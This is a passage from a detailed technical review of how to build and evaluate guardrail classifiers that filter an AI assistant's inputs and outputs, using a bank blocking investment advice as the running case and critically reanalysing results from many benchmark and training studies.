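Choi and colleagues retrained ExpGuard without its specialised data, which made up 19,907 of its 56,653 training examples. Across the three fields, F1 on requests fell from 0.933 to 0.853, barely above WildGuard's 0.844. The specialised examples therefore account for nearly all of ExpGuard's lead over WildGuard on requests.

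On answers, F1 fell only from 0.927 to 0.920, so most of ExpGuard's large lead over WildGuard (0.774) must have another cause. The stricter AEGIS scored 0.872 without any of the new data. Perhaps harm that is hard to spot in a technical request is explicit in the answer. If so, specialised training would matter more for checking inputs than outputs, though the poor results on Bloomberg's longer answers suggest this may not hold for financial advice.

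The same process produced ExpGuard's training and test data, so the model may have learned to recognise GPT-4o's style as well as the risks. ExpGuard's lead could be smaller on real requests. Some labels are also debatable. One example labelled harmful asks how to make a guaranteed profit by betting with several bookmakers, which according to the paper isn't always illegal.

### Medical answers

The most recent test is in medicine and includes some of the newest models. The LingSante MedGuard Team's *LingSante MedGuard Technical Report* (2026) presents a benchmark of 7,294 pairs of answers. Each pair has a safe and an unsafe answer to the same medical question, so a guardrail can't succeed by recognising the subject alone. Physicians reviewed 500 answers in each of three areas (safety, compliance and ethics) and found 96% to 99% of the labels correct. The table gives average F1 over the benchmark's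 eight text-only parts.

| Model | Type | Average F1 |
|---|---|---:|
| Llama Guard 3 (8 billion parameters) | Fixed-taxonomy guardrail | 0.54 |
| Qwen3Guard (4 billion) | Fixed-taxonomy guardrail | 0.56 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard (20 billion) | Policy-reading guardrail | 0.65 |
| Qwen3.5 (4 billion) | General model | 0.75 |
| LingSante MedGuard (4 billion) | Medical guardrail | 0.80 |
| Claude Fable 5 | General model | 0.85 |
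| LingSante MedGuard (27 billion) | Medical guardrail | 0.87 |

The small LingSante model is Qwen3.5 with added medical training, which raised its score by only about 0.06. Qwen3.5 already had most of the advantage over Llama Guard 3. A bank might therefore get better results by giving its rule to a capable general model than by choosing among older guardrails, though the general model could cost more to run.

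Medical training also helped beyond the main benchmark. The small LingSante model scored 0.82 on 2,810 chains of medical reasoning that the team adapted from another benchmark, while Qwen3.5 scored 0.68.

The benchmark's definition of "unsafe" puts general guardrails at a disadvantage. An answer counts as unsafe if it contains a violation, or if missing or conflicting information leaves serious doubt about its safety. A guardrail built to find harmful content would often let the second kind of answer pass, which would be correct under the guardrail's own rules. The comparison is also imperfect because, in one of the eight parts, the team tested its own models on different items from those used for the other models.

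Catching some errors requires specific knowledge. No model scored above 0.61 on dangerous combinations of medicines, and Claude Fable 5 scored 0.57. A clear policy won't help a guardrail that lacks information about which drugs interact. The bank would have a similar problem if it wanted to block wrong statements about its own fees.

### Other languages

If the bank serves customers in several languages, a guardrail that works in English may fail in the others. *UbuntuGuard* (Abdullahi, Mgonzo and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models in ten African languages. The tests were based on questions that 155 experts in six African countries wrote to provoke harmful answers. GPT-5 wrote a policy of five to eight rules for each question, and other language models wrote conversations that followed or broke it. Google Translate then translated the policies and conversations.

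| Model | F1, all in English | F1, conversation translated | F1, conversation and policy translated |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Llama Guard 3 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.38 |
| Qwen3Guard (8 billion parameters) | 0.64 | 0.30 | 0.42 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard (20 billion) | 0.97 | 0.85 | 0.78 |
| DeepSeek-3.1 (general model) | 0.98 | 0.83 | 0.81 |

Even in English, the fixed-taxonomy guardrails scored far below the two models in the table that can apply a written policy, so language could not have caused the gap. The policies concerned local matters that the guardrails' taxonomies don't list. The F1 of those two models still fell by almost 0.2 when everything was in an African language.

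Translating the policy as well as the conversation made gpt-oss-safeguard perform worse, and the larger version's score fell from 0.81 to 0.52. DynaGuard, another guardrail that reads a policy, improved from 0.68 to 0.75 when the policy was translated too. A bank whose customers don't write in English might therefore do better to keep its policy in English with some guardrails but not others, and would have to test both versions of the policy.

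The average results hide large differences between languages. With the policy in English, the models misclassified 19% of Swahili conversations and 41% of those in Ewe, a language spoken in Ghana. Some of these errors may come from the translations, which only four volunteers checked, each reading 20 examples in one language. Abdullahi and colleagues applied the resulting quality threshold to the languages nobody had checked. Real customers also mix languages and use slang, which machine translation won't reproduce.

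*From Evaluation to Guardrails* (Pakzad, 2026) describes work at Mozilla.ai on advice for refugees and asylum seekers. Native speakers judged a model's answers in five languages, and the team turned the recurring failures into guardrail policies in English and Farsi. The guardrails gave different scores depending on which language the same policy was written in. They also approved answers they could not check, such as referrals to an organisation that might not exist.

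The team then gave its guardrail access to tools such as web search, and 35 conference participants compared it with a version without tools. The two versions gave the same verdict 90% of the time, but in one case the search turned up a factual error that the version without tools had missed. A bank would need similar tools to check whether an interest rate quoted by its assistant was still current.

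### Withholding a category from training

In all these tests, outsiders usually can't tell whether the guardrail's makers included the tested risks in their training data. Researchers can remove this doubt by training a classifier themselves and leaving out a whole category of risk.

In *A Lightweight Explainable Guardrail for Prompt Safety*, Islam and Surdeanu (2026) tested a classifier with 86 million parameters, about the size a bank might train for itself. They chose four categories at random from a public dataset and removed every example of them from the training data. They then compared how well this classifier and a version trained on all the data labeled prompts as safe or unsafe.

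| Withheld category | F1 with the category in training | F1 without it |
|---|---:|---:|
| Violence and physical harm | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| False or misleading information | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Fraud and help with illegal activities | 0.90 | 0.89 |
| Copyright violations | 0.87 | 0.62 |

Islam and Surdeanu conclude that the classifier learned general signs of unsafe behaviour. But part of this result may come from similarities between the withheld categories and those left in training. The training categories included "Causing material harm by disseminating misinformation", which is almost the same as the withheld category on false information. Others covered cyberattacks, hate speech and encouragement of unsafe actions, which probably share much of their language with violence and fraud. No other category in the dataset closely resembles copyright.

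Investment advice looks more like copyright than like violence. A request for a song's lyrics or a question about buying a fund sounds innocent, and is a problem only because of copyright law or financial regulation. A guardrail's general ability to recognize harmful content is unlikely to help much with either. But four categories are a small sample, and the bank could get better evidence by running a similar test with its own examples.

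### Listed, unlisted and unnamed risks

A guardrail can miss a risk because its maker defined the risk differently or left it out, or because nobody has thought of it yet. The bank would need to respond differently in each case.

A guardrail may list a risk but define it differently from the customer. Llama Guard 3 has a "Specialized Advice" category that includes financial advice, yet it caught only 32% of the inputs in Bloomberg's category. It uses the MLCommons taxonomy, which lets a model give such advice with a disclaimer, so a customer who asks for it has not necessarily broken the rule. Llama Guard 3 also did worse on familiar risks. Its published F1 is 0.94 on its own test data, but it scored 0.34 on headline risk in the Bloomberg study, which was stricter because the guardrail also had to name the right category. After reading examples, Gehrmann and colleagues concluded that different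 definitions could not explain most of the drop.

Training data can change a guardrail's behaviour even when its design stays the same. Islam and Surdeanu trained a larger version of their classifier separately on two public datasets and tested it on harmless prompts that contain alarming words, such as a question about how to "kill" a computer process. It wrongly flagged 22% of them after training on one dataset and 1.6% after training on the other. The bank can therefore learn very little from a category's name and has to run its own labelled examples through the guardrail, including many harmless questions about funds. If violations usually score higher than harmless requests, a different threshold may be enough. Otherwise, the bank is no better off than if the category were missing.

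The bank may know about a risk that ready-made guardrails have no category for. None of the four guardrails in the Bloomberg study had a category for leaks of confidential information, and with their own categories they caught between 1% and 14% of such inputs. The bank can describe this risk and collect examples of it, so it can train a classifier or write a policy. Adding definitions to guardrails failed in 2025, but that is weak evidence against writing a policy, because those guardrails were not made to apply new rules. Newer models that read a policy score from 0.65 on the medical benchmark to 0.97 on the English version of the African one. Without testing, it is hard to predict where the bank's rule would fall in that range.

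The bank can't write a policy or collect examples for a risk that nobody has named yet. No benchmark can directly measure how a guardrail handles such a risk, since somebody has to name a risk before anyone can label examples of it. The nearest substitute is to test a guardrail on categories that were withheld from it. These tests suggest that a guardrail may catch a new risk that resembles an old one, but is more likely to miss one that depends on the rules of a particular business.

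The bank can reduce its exposure by defining what its assistant is for and blocking everything else. Bloomberg's taxonomy has a category of this kind, "Irrelevance", but the guardrails caught only 6% to 13% of irrelevant inputs because none had been set up to detect them. Such a rule would prevent unforeseen problems with medical advice, for example, but not a new kind of harmful answer about the bank's own funds. The bank would probably discover that kind of answer only by reading its logs or hearing from a customer.

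## Experiments: training a small classifier for one new risk from little data

If no ready-made guardrail catches investment advice reliably, the bank can train a small classifier that does. Training requires labelled examples, but a new assistant has no customers yet to supply them. Researchers have tried training classifiers on a few dozen or a few hundred examples, or on examples that a language model writes.

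### From thousands of examples to dozens

*Towards Agile Text Classifiers for Everyone* (Mozes, Hoffmann and colleagues, 2023), by a group mostly at Google, proposed "agile" classifiers, which a small organisation could build for its own policy within a day. The group used prompt-tuning, which leaves a large language model unchanged and trains only a short string of artificial "words" placed before each input. One of their test sets contained offensive remarks that people had written to fool an earlier classifier. Google's PaLM model, with 62 billion parameters, reached an F1 of 0.77 on it after training on 80 examples. A BERT model trained on 24,000 examples had reached 0.67.

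Eighty examples were enough only for the very large model. T5, with 11 billion parameters, scored 0.18 on the same test after 80 examples and 0.91 after 2,000. For most of their tasks, Mozes and colleagues also used 500 more labelled examples to choose which version of the trained model to keep, so the total needed was closer to 580. A bank using this method would also have to run a 62-billion-parameter model for every check, which gives up the main advantage of a dedicated classifier.

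Singapore's Government Technology Agency wanted filters that were ready before an application had any users. Chua, Chan and Khoo (2024), in *A Flexible Large Language Models Guardrail Development Methodology*, describe its filter for off-topic requests, such as a user asking a health-policy chatbot for a Python program. They first defined "off-topic" and listed difficult cases, including very short and multilingual requests. They then used GPT-4o to generate more than two million pairs of a system prompt (a developer's instructions to an assistant) and a user's request, half of them off-topic. They fine-tuned two small models on a small part of this data, one with 33 million parameters. Because the filter takes the system prompt as input along with the request, it can work for many applications without retraining.

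On about 17,000 synthetic pairs that Chua and colleagues had kept out of training, both models had a ROC-AUC of 0.99. (This is the chance that a classifier scores a random violation higher than a random harmless item, so 0.5 is guessing.) On JailbreakBench, a public set of jailbreaks and harmless requests, the scores were 0.80 and 0.92. The test itself may explain part of the drop, because each request was paired with a random system prompt, so many of the "harmless" requests were probably off-topic too.

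GPT-4o mini also reached 0.99 on the synthetic pairs without training, though with somewhat more false alarms. The small models' main advantage was therefore their low cost and speed. They take about 30 milliseconds per pair on an older graphics processor. The agency has used the filter internally since September 2024.

### Writing the definition

The people or models that write and label a dedicated classifier's examples read the policy, but the classifier itself is never given it. *Granite. Trust Policy Tools* (Baracaldo, Mello and colleagues, 2026) describes IBM's Granite.Trust tools, which store each rule in a structured file that lists what a reply cannot and may contain. The bank's file might forbid any recommendation to buy, sell or hold a product and allow explanations of fees and risks. The list of allowed content is particularly useful for training because it shows where to look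 for hard negatives.

Agreeing on such definitions takes people with different skills. In a trial at IBM, five legal, security and AI specialists revised 102 draft policies, and a sixth person, who had the authority to approve them, made the final decisions. They ended up with 80, partly because many drafts overlapped. The approver also rejected some because the risk didn't need a rule in that setting. In a smaller trial, three lawyers wrote a policy from scratch. They found the format easy to follow but copied the file into Word to edit it.

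If the definition leaves something open, the people labelling the examples will decide it, often without recording the decision. Šuppa and Kopčan (2026), in *Do We Still Need Fine-Tuned Classifiers?*, gave a general model the label definitions from published papers and compared it with each paper's own method. The general model scored lower on 34 of 46 test sets, and on 18 of those they thought the main cause was a labelling habit that wasn't clear from the label's name. In one hate-speech dataset, for example, annotators used "Incitement to Violence" for posts that promoted hate groups.

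A classifier trained on labels from the bank's compliance staff can learn habits like this, but one trained on synthetic examples probably can't, because the model that generates the examples is given only the written definition.

### Collecting violations and hard negatives

Public datasets are unlikely to cover the bank's risk. Baracaldo and colleagues mention that ready-made data on discussion of competitors is hard to find. Even familiar risks can have very few examples. In *Lightweight Safety Guardrails Using Fine-tuned BERT Embeddings*, Zheng, Rana and Stolcke (2024) trained on 8,637 items from a public safety dataset, including only 22 threats and one case of fraud.

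Alternatively, a language model can write the examples, but Baracaldo and colleagues warn that a model asked only for "unsafe" examples follows its own training on what is harmful. If asked for unsafe financial questions, it might write about money laundering and insider trading and never produce "Should I buy this fund today?"

IBM's tools address this by including the policy in the generator's instructions. A model uses a few sample requests as a guide to write new ones meant to draw out a forbidden reply. The software removes near-duplicates, and Granite Guardian keeps only the requests it classifies as unsafe. A model then writes a safe reply to each one, and Granite Guardian checks the replies. For some risks, the openly available models had difficulty producing any violations, so the team gave them more samples. The bank should have less difficulty, since few models would refuse to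 write a question about buying a fund.

The tools produce unsafe requests with safe replies, which can teach a chat model how to decline. The bank would have to change this process to train a classifier, because the tools discard the hard negatives (safe requests that resemble unsafe ones) that a classifier also needs. If the training set has "Is this fund a good buy?" but not "What does this fund buy?", the classifier may learn to flag any request that mentions buying and funds.

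Licences are another obstacle, because many models' terms forbid using their output to train other models. IBM's sample configuration uses a downloadable model from Mistral to write the examples. Chua and colleagues used GPT-4o, so a company copying their method would need to check OpenAI's terms before generating examples.

Synthetic examples can also teach a classifier to recognise machine-written text instead of the risk itself. *Fence* (Lakara, Shi and Silavong, 2026) trained filters for two internal financial applications at JPMorgan Chase. This problem could have arisen there because the harmless examples were real queries from the applications' logs, while a language model wrote all the violations. To make the two harder to tell apart, a second model tried to distinguish the invented queries from the real ones and explained which signs it found, and the system rewrote the first model's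 instructions to remove those signs.

This extra work improved both filters. Lakara and colleagues report macro F1, the average of the F1 scores for violations and harmless items. It rose from 0.86 when the generator made a single attempt to 0.92 for the filter against prompt injection (text that tries to override an assistant's instructions), and from 0.45 to 0.66 for the off-topic filter. The bank could also use one model to write both the violations and the harmless examples, so that the filter can't tell them apart by style, but the harmless ones might then sound less like the bank's customers.

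Generating more synthetic data doesn't reliably improve a classifier. Ilin, Matevosyan and colleagues at Apple trained a 300-million-parameter classifier on different amounts of synthetic data (*Lightweight Safety Guardrails via Synthetic Data and RL-guided Adversarial Training*, 2025). On ToxicChat, a set of real users' requests, F1 was 0.59 with 100,000 synthetic examples and 0.55 with a million. On another test set, the classifier trained on a million examples did better. When they kept only the synthetic examples that most resembled a small set of real ones, F1 on ToxicChat rose to 0.77. A small sample of real customer questions may therefore help the bank more than several hundred thousand synthetic ones.

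### Checking the labels

A generator often writes something other than what it was supposed to write, which leaves the example with a wrong label. Ilin and colleagues accidentally made this worse by rewarding their generator for examples that were difficult for the classifier. Wrong labels are difficult for a classifier to predict, so the generator soon began to produce safe requests labelled unsafe and unsafe requests labelled safe.

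The experiments tested several ways to find bad labels. One removed the examples that the classifier still got badly wrong after repeated training, which raised F1 on ToxicChat from 0.49 to 0.59. Another had several language models vote on each example and discarded it if they confidently disagreed with its label.

For a small dataset, the bank could have people read every example. At a minute each, 1,000 examples would take one compliance officer about 17 hours. Having two officers read the full set would double the paid time, but their disagreements would show where the definition is unclear.

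### Fine-tuning, setting the threshold and testing

Training is usually the cheapest step. Lakara and colleagues fine-tuned a one-billion-parameter model on 500 to 1,000 queries, using a single graphics processor of a type released in 2018. They used LoRA, which trains a small set of added parameters and leaves the rest of the model unchanged.

An even simpler model is worth trying first. In *Train After You Measure*, Lucca (2026) sorted one person's emails with a word-frequency model and two fine-tuned language models, using up to 587 labelled emails. On three yes-or-no questions, such as whether an email needed a reply, the word-frequency model averaged 93% accuracy and answered in under a millisecond, while the language models averaged about 90%. This wasn't a safety task, and the test had only 135 emails. The word-frequency model also never recognised the two rarest kinds of email, which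 had seven and eight training examples. A filter for a rare violation could fail in the same way.

Developers have to set the classifier's threshold using realistic traffic. Chua and colleagues report that thresholds between 0.4 and 0.6 were typical in their agency, and they suggest pilot tests with real users. Half of their synthetic requests were off-topic, but violations may be a tiny share of what a bank's customers write. A request that scores 0.5 can therefore be almost certainly harmless in use, even if requests with that score in the training data were as likely as not to be violations.

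The JPMorgan study is unusual in testing only on real queries labelled by people, and its results are mixed. The prompt-injection filter was right on 95% of 581 queries. The off-topic filter was right on 76% of 200 queries, but 154 of these were harmless, so a filter that never flagged anything would have scored 77%. Its accuracy and macro F1 imply that it caught about half of the off-topic queries and wrongly flagged about 15% of the harmless ones, and few banks could deploy a filter with that many false alarms.

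Lakara and colleagues conclude that their trained models beat a prompted GPT-5.2. But on the off-topic task, GPT-5.2 caught only about two of the 46 violations, judging by its scores, which suggests that something was wrong with its instructions. Another language model wrote them, so that careful prompt writing would not favour one side. A bank choosing between training and prompting would write the prompt carefully, so this comparison probably overstates the benefit of training.

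### How BARRED writes and checks its examples

*BARRED* (Mazza and Levi, 2026) is the most detailed recent attempt to automate this whole process. The user supplies a written rule and 10 to 30 unlabelled samples of the kind of text the classifier will check. GPT-5-mini, a small reasoning model from OpenAI, does all the writing and judging.

The system first prompts the model to list dimensions, which are features of a text that could affect the verdict. It then lists possible values for each one. For a rule against revealing employees' GPS coordinates, one value was coordinates of a landmark rather than a person. For the bank, a dimension might be how the customer refers to a product, and one value might be comparing two funds' fees without asking which is better. These dimensions and values are meant to keep the generator from repeating the same few typical cases.

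Next, the system picks a value and a verdict at random and prompts the model for a case that fits both and lies close to the rule's boundary. The model must also explain why the verdict is right.

The case then goes to a debate. An advocate argues for the intended label and never changes its position. Two judges, one told to be lenient and the other strict, each give their own verdict. If they don't both accept the label, they read the other arguments and vote again. The system keeps the case only if both judges accept the label by the end of the second round. Otherwise, the system gives the generator the objections to try again. After a set number of failures, it discards the case.

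In one run, the generator was supposed to write a conversation that did not break the rule on GPS coordinates, but it wrote one in which the assistant gave out the locations of three named technicians. Both judges rejected the label that the conversation followed the rule. In the next version, the assistant refused to share the technicians' locations and gave the coordinates of two service centres instead.

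More than 30% of the 1,350 debates for one task had such a problem, either a disagreement between the judges or a joint verdict against the intended label. The debates would still cost less than $100 in total, even at a cent per model call, because 1,350 cases at up to seven calls each need fewer than 9,500 calls.

### How well the trained models did

Mazza and Levi generated 1,000 examples for each of four tasks and used them to fine-tune several models. The first task is to check whether a customer service assistant responds properly when a user repeats the same message three times, and the second is to check whether it reveals employees' coordinates. The third is to check whether an AI agent's research plan follows its instructions, and the fourth is to detect health advice. The table shows accuracy on the human-curated test items. The 3B and 14B models are versions of Alibaba's Qwen2.5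 with 3 and 14 billion parameters.

| Task | Test items | Fine-tuned 3B | Fine-tuned 14B | gpt-oss-safeguard-20B | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Repeated messages | 158 | 0.92 | 0.93 | 0.89 | 0.94 |
| Employees' coordinates | 112 | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.77 | 0.87 |
| Research plans | 164 | 0.87 | 0.92 | 0.87 | 0.92 |
| Health advice | 200 | 0.79 | 0.85 | 0.75 | 0.73 |

GPT-5-mini beat the 3B model on three of the four tasks, although according to the paper's summary, small models trained this way consistently outperform the leading commercial models. The 3B model beat gpt-oss-safeguard on three tasks and tied with it on research plans, but the paper describes the 3B model as ahead on every benchmark.

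Most of these differences are small enough to be due to chance. Each task has 112 to 200 items, so if two models' results are treated as independent samples, their accuracies have to differ by roughly 6 to 11 percentage points, depending on the task, before chance becomes an unlikely explanation. The 3B model's differences from gpt-oss-safeguard and GPT-5-mini are all below the threshold for their task. Since all the models answered the same items, an item-by-item comparison might detect smaller differences.

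Across all 634 items in the four tasks, the 14B model was right about 89% of the time, GPT-5-mini 86%, the 3B model 84% and gpt-oss-safeguard 82%. Sampling error could explain the 14B model's lead over GPT-5-mini, but not its lead over gpt-oss-safeguard. The lead over GPT-5-mini comes entirely from health advice, where GPT-5-mini did unusually badly. GPT-4.1, an older OpenAI model, scored 0.85 on that task without any training for it, the same as the 14B model.

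The comparison may also be unfair to gpt-oss-safeguard. It received the same prompt as the other models, with only one sentence of rules for each of the two customer-service tasks, whereas OpenAI recommends a policy of about a page.

The benefit of training a particular small model is much clearer. Before fine-tuning, the 14B model's accuracy was between 0.48 and 0.60 on the four tasks, not much better than guessing. Fine-tuning added 25 to 45 percentage points. For the bank, this means that 1,000 synthetic examples can make such a model about as accurate as the larger model that wrote the examples, and it costs less to run.

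Among model versions with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, accuracy on repeated messages levelled off early, while accuracy on coordinates and health advice kept rising with size. Going from 3 to 14 billion parameters added only one point on repeated messages but five or six on the other three tasks. The bank might therefore need a larger model for investment advice, where the verdict depends on meaning, than for a rule that mostly involves counting.

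### What the label check contributed

When Mazza and Levi trained on the generator's first attempts without checking or rewriting them, accuracy on human-curated items fell from 0.85 to 0.58. That 27-point drop is too large to be sampling error on test sets of this size. When a single model criticised and revised its own examples, accuracy was 0.53.

Unchecked labels may do less harm in other projects, because BARRED is designed to generate borderline cases, which a generator is most likely to mislabel. The experiment also doesn't show that a debate is necessary. It didn't compare debate with a simple vote between independent models or with a person reading the examples, and either might have worked about as well.

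### What synthetic test sets hide

Mazza and Levi also built a synthetic test set for each task, using a procedure similar to the one for the training data, and had a person verify every item. On employees' coordinates, the 3B model was wrong on 5% of the synthetic items and 20% of the human-curated ones. On health advice, it was wrong on 5% and 21%. A bank that had only the synthetic results would expect an error rate about a quarter of the one on the human-curated items.

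The fine-tuned model had probably learned some of the generator's patterns, but that can't fully explain the gap. GPT-5-mini, which wasn't trained on these examples, also did much better on the synthetic items for both tasks. It had written those items, which may have made them easier for it. Human verification corrects wrong labels, but it can't add kinds of question that the generator never produced. On repeated messages, however, the 3B model did slightly better on the human-curated items.

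Even the human-curated sets differ from real traffic. Only 22 of the 112 items on employees' coordinates came from the original benchmark, and the researchers added the rest. For research plans, an annotator created the violations by adding faults to 82 valid plans. The paper reports accuracy on deliberately balanced sets, so it doesn't show how many harmless requests each filter would block.

Both researchers work for Plurai, a company that sells tools for building guardrails. They chose the tasks, wrote or commissioned many of the test items and ran the competing models. They have published their code and data, so others can repeat the comparison. Until someone does, the bank should treat the results as a vendor's claims.

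### How accuracy rises with the number of examples

Independent studies give a better idea of how many labels are worth paying for. In *Semi-Supervised Learning for Large Language Models Safety and Content Moderation* (2025), Dinută, Sîrbu and Rebedea trained a DeBERTa classifier of about 180 million parameters to separate harmful from harmless text. The table shows its F1 on test items from the same dataset as the training examples.

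| Labelled examples | F1 on requests | F1 on answers |
|---|---:|---:|
| 200 | 0.75 | 0.59 |
| 2,000 | 0.83 | 0.69 |
| All (77,000 requests or 34,000 answers) | 0.87 | 0.72 |

At a minute per label, labeling the first 2,000 requests would take about 33 hours. Labeling the other 75,000 would take 1,250 hours and add only 0.04 to F1. Dinută and colleagues recovered most of that difference without more human labels by having the classifier label the remaining requests and training it on its most confident labels. With 2,000 human labels, this raised F1 to 0.86. The bank could do something similar once it has logs, but it would have to test the result carefully, because the same method lowered F1 from 0.66 to 0.59 on OpenAI's moderation data.

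These figures are for harmful content in general, which covers many subjects. A single narrow rule might need fewer examples, or more if the boundary is subtle. In the email study, Lucca found that the smaller language model gained little after 300 labels when sorting emails by type, though the test was too small to show exactly where the gains leveled off.

The number of labels needed also depends on the model. Šuppa and Kopčan used 500 training labels, plus a validation set, on 13 tasks from published papers, most of them unrelated to safety. Small models similar to BERT closed a median of 59% of the performance gap between an untrained general model and the paper's own method, while a fine-tuned model with 27 billion parameters closed 97%. A larger model can thus save the bank labelling work, as it did in the 2023 Google experiments, but it costs more to run on every request.

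Šuppa and Kopčan also used the same labels without fine-tuning any language model. Software rewrote the questions they asked the general model, and a simple statistical model combined the answers. This closed 72% of the gap, more than the small fine-tuned models did, and each search for better questions cost a median of $1.66.

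## Experiments: writing a policy instead of training a classifier

The bank can also use a guardrail that someone else has trained to read a written policy. The bank can then change a rule by editing the policy instead of collecting examples and fine-tuning again. Older guardrails mostly failed when Gehrmann and colleagues added financial categories to the guardrails' prompts, so the bank needs to know what the makers of newer ones do differently.

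### Training a model on many policies

A guardrail trained on one fixed policy can learn to ignore the policy's wording, as the older guardrails apparently did. Developers of guardrails that take a policy as input therefore vary the policy during training.

In *DynaGuard*, Hoover, Baherwani and colleagues (2025) describe one such family of models from the University of Maryland and Capital One, a US bank. They wrote about 500 detailed rules by hand, used language models to expand these to 5,000, and combined them into 40,000 policies. Most policies have a few rules, but some have dozens. For each policy, a language model wrote a conversation between a customer and a company's assistant. In some, the customer tries to talk the assistant into breaking a rule.

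GPT-4o labeled the conversations by checking each one against the rules one at a time, which general models do better than judging many rules together. A conversation counted as a violation if it broke any rule. DynaGuard has to reach the same verdict when given all the rules at once. Three people checked 743 of the harder examples and agreed closely with the labels (Cohen's kappa of 0.85).

Hoover and colleagues fine-tuned their models on 80,000 examples. Half came from this dataset and half from existing safety datasets, which they had converted into simple policies. A third of the examples included written reasoning before the verdict. They then used reinforcement learning, which rewards good outputs, on another 11,000 examples.

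DynaGuard's makers tested models on 543 conversations that use no rule from the training set. Llama Guard 3 had an F1 of only 0.13, even with an added category for policy violations. They report that the 8-billion-parameter DynaGuard beat GPT-4o mini, a small general model from OpenAI.

Chakrabarti, Willner and colleagues (2025), in *CoPE*, went further in forcing their model to use the policy by including contradictory policies in its training data, so a text that breaks one policy can comply with another. The model has 9 billion parameters and comes from Zentropi, a content moderation company. They report that it is at least as accurate as much larger models in seven areas, including hate speech, self-harm and drug sales. These are the usual subjects of content moderation, and none is close to investment advice.

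In *SingGuard* (2026), the SingGuard Team at Ant Group, a Chinese financial technology company, edits the rules instead. The team narrows a rule or adds an exemption, then relabels the same text under the new version. The training data also includes entirely new rules, some of them against particular kinds of financial advice.

### From policy and content to a verdict

When the bank uses a model like this, its software builds a prompt from instructions on how to answer, the policy, and the request or answer to check. The model processes the whole prompt and produces a verdict, with or without written reasoning.

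OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard works through the policy in writing before it gives a verdict. DynaGuard can do the same, or answer immediately and explain afterwards. The software selects the mode by starting the model's reply with one of two markers. In tests by Hoover and colleagues, answering immediately changed F1 by only 1.3 percentage points. CoPE is built for speed, and its makers report that it takes less than 200 milliseconds on an A100, a data-centre graphics processor. They also write that real-time filtering requires a response within 100 milliseconds, and their figure doesn't establish that CoPE meets that limit.

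In *ADAGUARD*, Kazemi Rad, Dai and colleagues (2026) timed several guardrails on the same four A100s. They work at Capital One and were testing their own model, AdaGuard, which can decide for each policy whether to write out its reasoning. The table shows F1 on policies they kept out of AdaGuard's training, and average output and time across all their tests.

| Model | F1 on new policies | Output tokens | Seconds per item |
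|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Llama Guard 3 (8 billion parameters) | 0.74 | 3 | 0.8 |
| DynaGuard (8 billion), verdict only | 0.80 | 58 | 2.3 |
| DynaGuard (8 billion), with reasoning | 0.79 | 151 | 6.7 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard (20 billion), low reasoning | 0.87 | 199 | 8.1 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard (20 billion), medium | 0.87 | 570 | 22.1 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard (20 billion), high | 0.78 | 1,600 | 63.0 |
| AdaGuard, verdict only | 0.87 | 116 | 2.6 |
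| AdaGuard, reasoning when needed | 0.88 | 669 | 7.5 |
| AdaGuard, reasoning always | 0.88 | 1,069 | 11.6 |
| Gemma 4 (26 billion), a general model | 0.89 | 121 | 3.9 |

More reasoning brought little or no benefit. At its highest setting, gpt-oss-safeguard wrote eight times as much as at its lowest and was less accurate. The cause is unclear, but long replies may simply have been cut off before the verdict. With a one-page policy and Groq's prices, the high setting would raise the cost of a million checks from about $112 to $532. The delays depend heavily on hardware. On the machines used in these experiments, gpt-oss-safeguard produced about 25 tokens a second, a fortieth of the speed Groq advertises.

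Rewards during training taught AdaGuard when to reason. It gained 1.5 points when reasoning corrected a wrong verdict and lost 1.25 when reasoning made a correct verdict wrong. Choosing when to reason cut its output by 37% compared with always reasoning, with no loss of F1 on new policies. But Gemma 4, which is not a dedicated guardrail, scored slightly higher and took about half the time. The test policies also came from the same process as AdaGuard's training data, which probably helped AdaGuard. Its main advantage over Gemma 4 is its much smaller size.

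The bank might still get better results from a classifier of its own. OpenAI acknowledges that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good examples can outperform gpt-oss-safeguard, and Mazza and Levi's larger model outperformed it with far fewer examples.

### Bluesky's policy, as instructions and as examples

The most useful evidence on how to write a policy comes from social media. In *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?*, Majumdar, Paul and colleagues (2026) studied Bluesky, a network whose posts and moderation labels are public. From 1.14 billion posts published between March and December 2025, they took four sets of 1,000: random posts, posts that Bluesky had labelled as harmful, unlabelled posts that closely resembled the labelled ones, and posts from verified organisations. Two of the researchers labelled every post under Bluesky's definitions, and a third settled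 most of the disagreements. They judged 2.7% of the random posts to be violations.

The policy has three parts: definitions of labels such as "rude" and "threat" (242 words), the principles behind the policy (1,574 words), and detailed rules on scope and exceptions (1,198 words). Bluesky does not publish the rules its human moderators use, so the researchers reconstructed the detailed rules, mostly from the documentation of a commercial image classifier that Bluesky relies on. The result only approximates Bluesky's real policy.

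General models that process both text and images were given the policy. The table shows the results on random posts with all three parts included.

| Model | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 0.55 | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| Gemma 4 (31 billion parameters) | 0.42 | 0.67 | 0.52 |
| Qwen3.5 (27 billion) | 0.44 | 0.62 | 0.52 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.31 | 0.58 | 0.41 |
| Bluesky's own system | 1.00 | 0.12 | 0.22 |

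The ranking of the four models is uncertain because the random posts included only about 27 violations, which gives a recall of 0.67 a margin of error of roughly 18 percentage points. The gap between the models and Bluesky's own system is too large to be chance. Bluesky's system made no false alarms on these posts but missed almost nine violations in ten. Gemini's precision and recall imply that it wrongly flagged about 1.5% of harmless posts, which is more than the 1% that the bank allows for all twelve of its filters combined.

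The detailed rules made the most difference. With only the definitions, the models flagged far too many posts. Adding the rules on scope and exceptions roughly halved the number of flags and raised F1 by up to 25%. The principles also helped, but less consistently. This suggests that "do not give investment advice" would be a poor policy on its own, and that the bank's time is best spent writing the exceptions, such as explaining a fund's fees or stating its past returns.

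Majumdar and colleagues also tried replacing the principles and detailed rules with past decisions, ten for each label. They tested random examples, the most typical posts for each label, and the posts most similar to the one under review. Typical examples worked best. Gemini scored 0.59 with them, almost the same as with the full policy, but Gemma 4 fell to 0.47 and the Qwen models also did worse. With the most similar examples, the models flagged too many posts, especially as "rude". Perhaps a prompt full of similar violations makes the post under review look like a violation too.

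Examples also made Gemma 4 more than six times slower and multiplied the cost by 2.7 for Gemini and by 32 for GPT-5.6. Many of these examples contained images, so a bank that checks only text would see smaller increases in time and cost.

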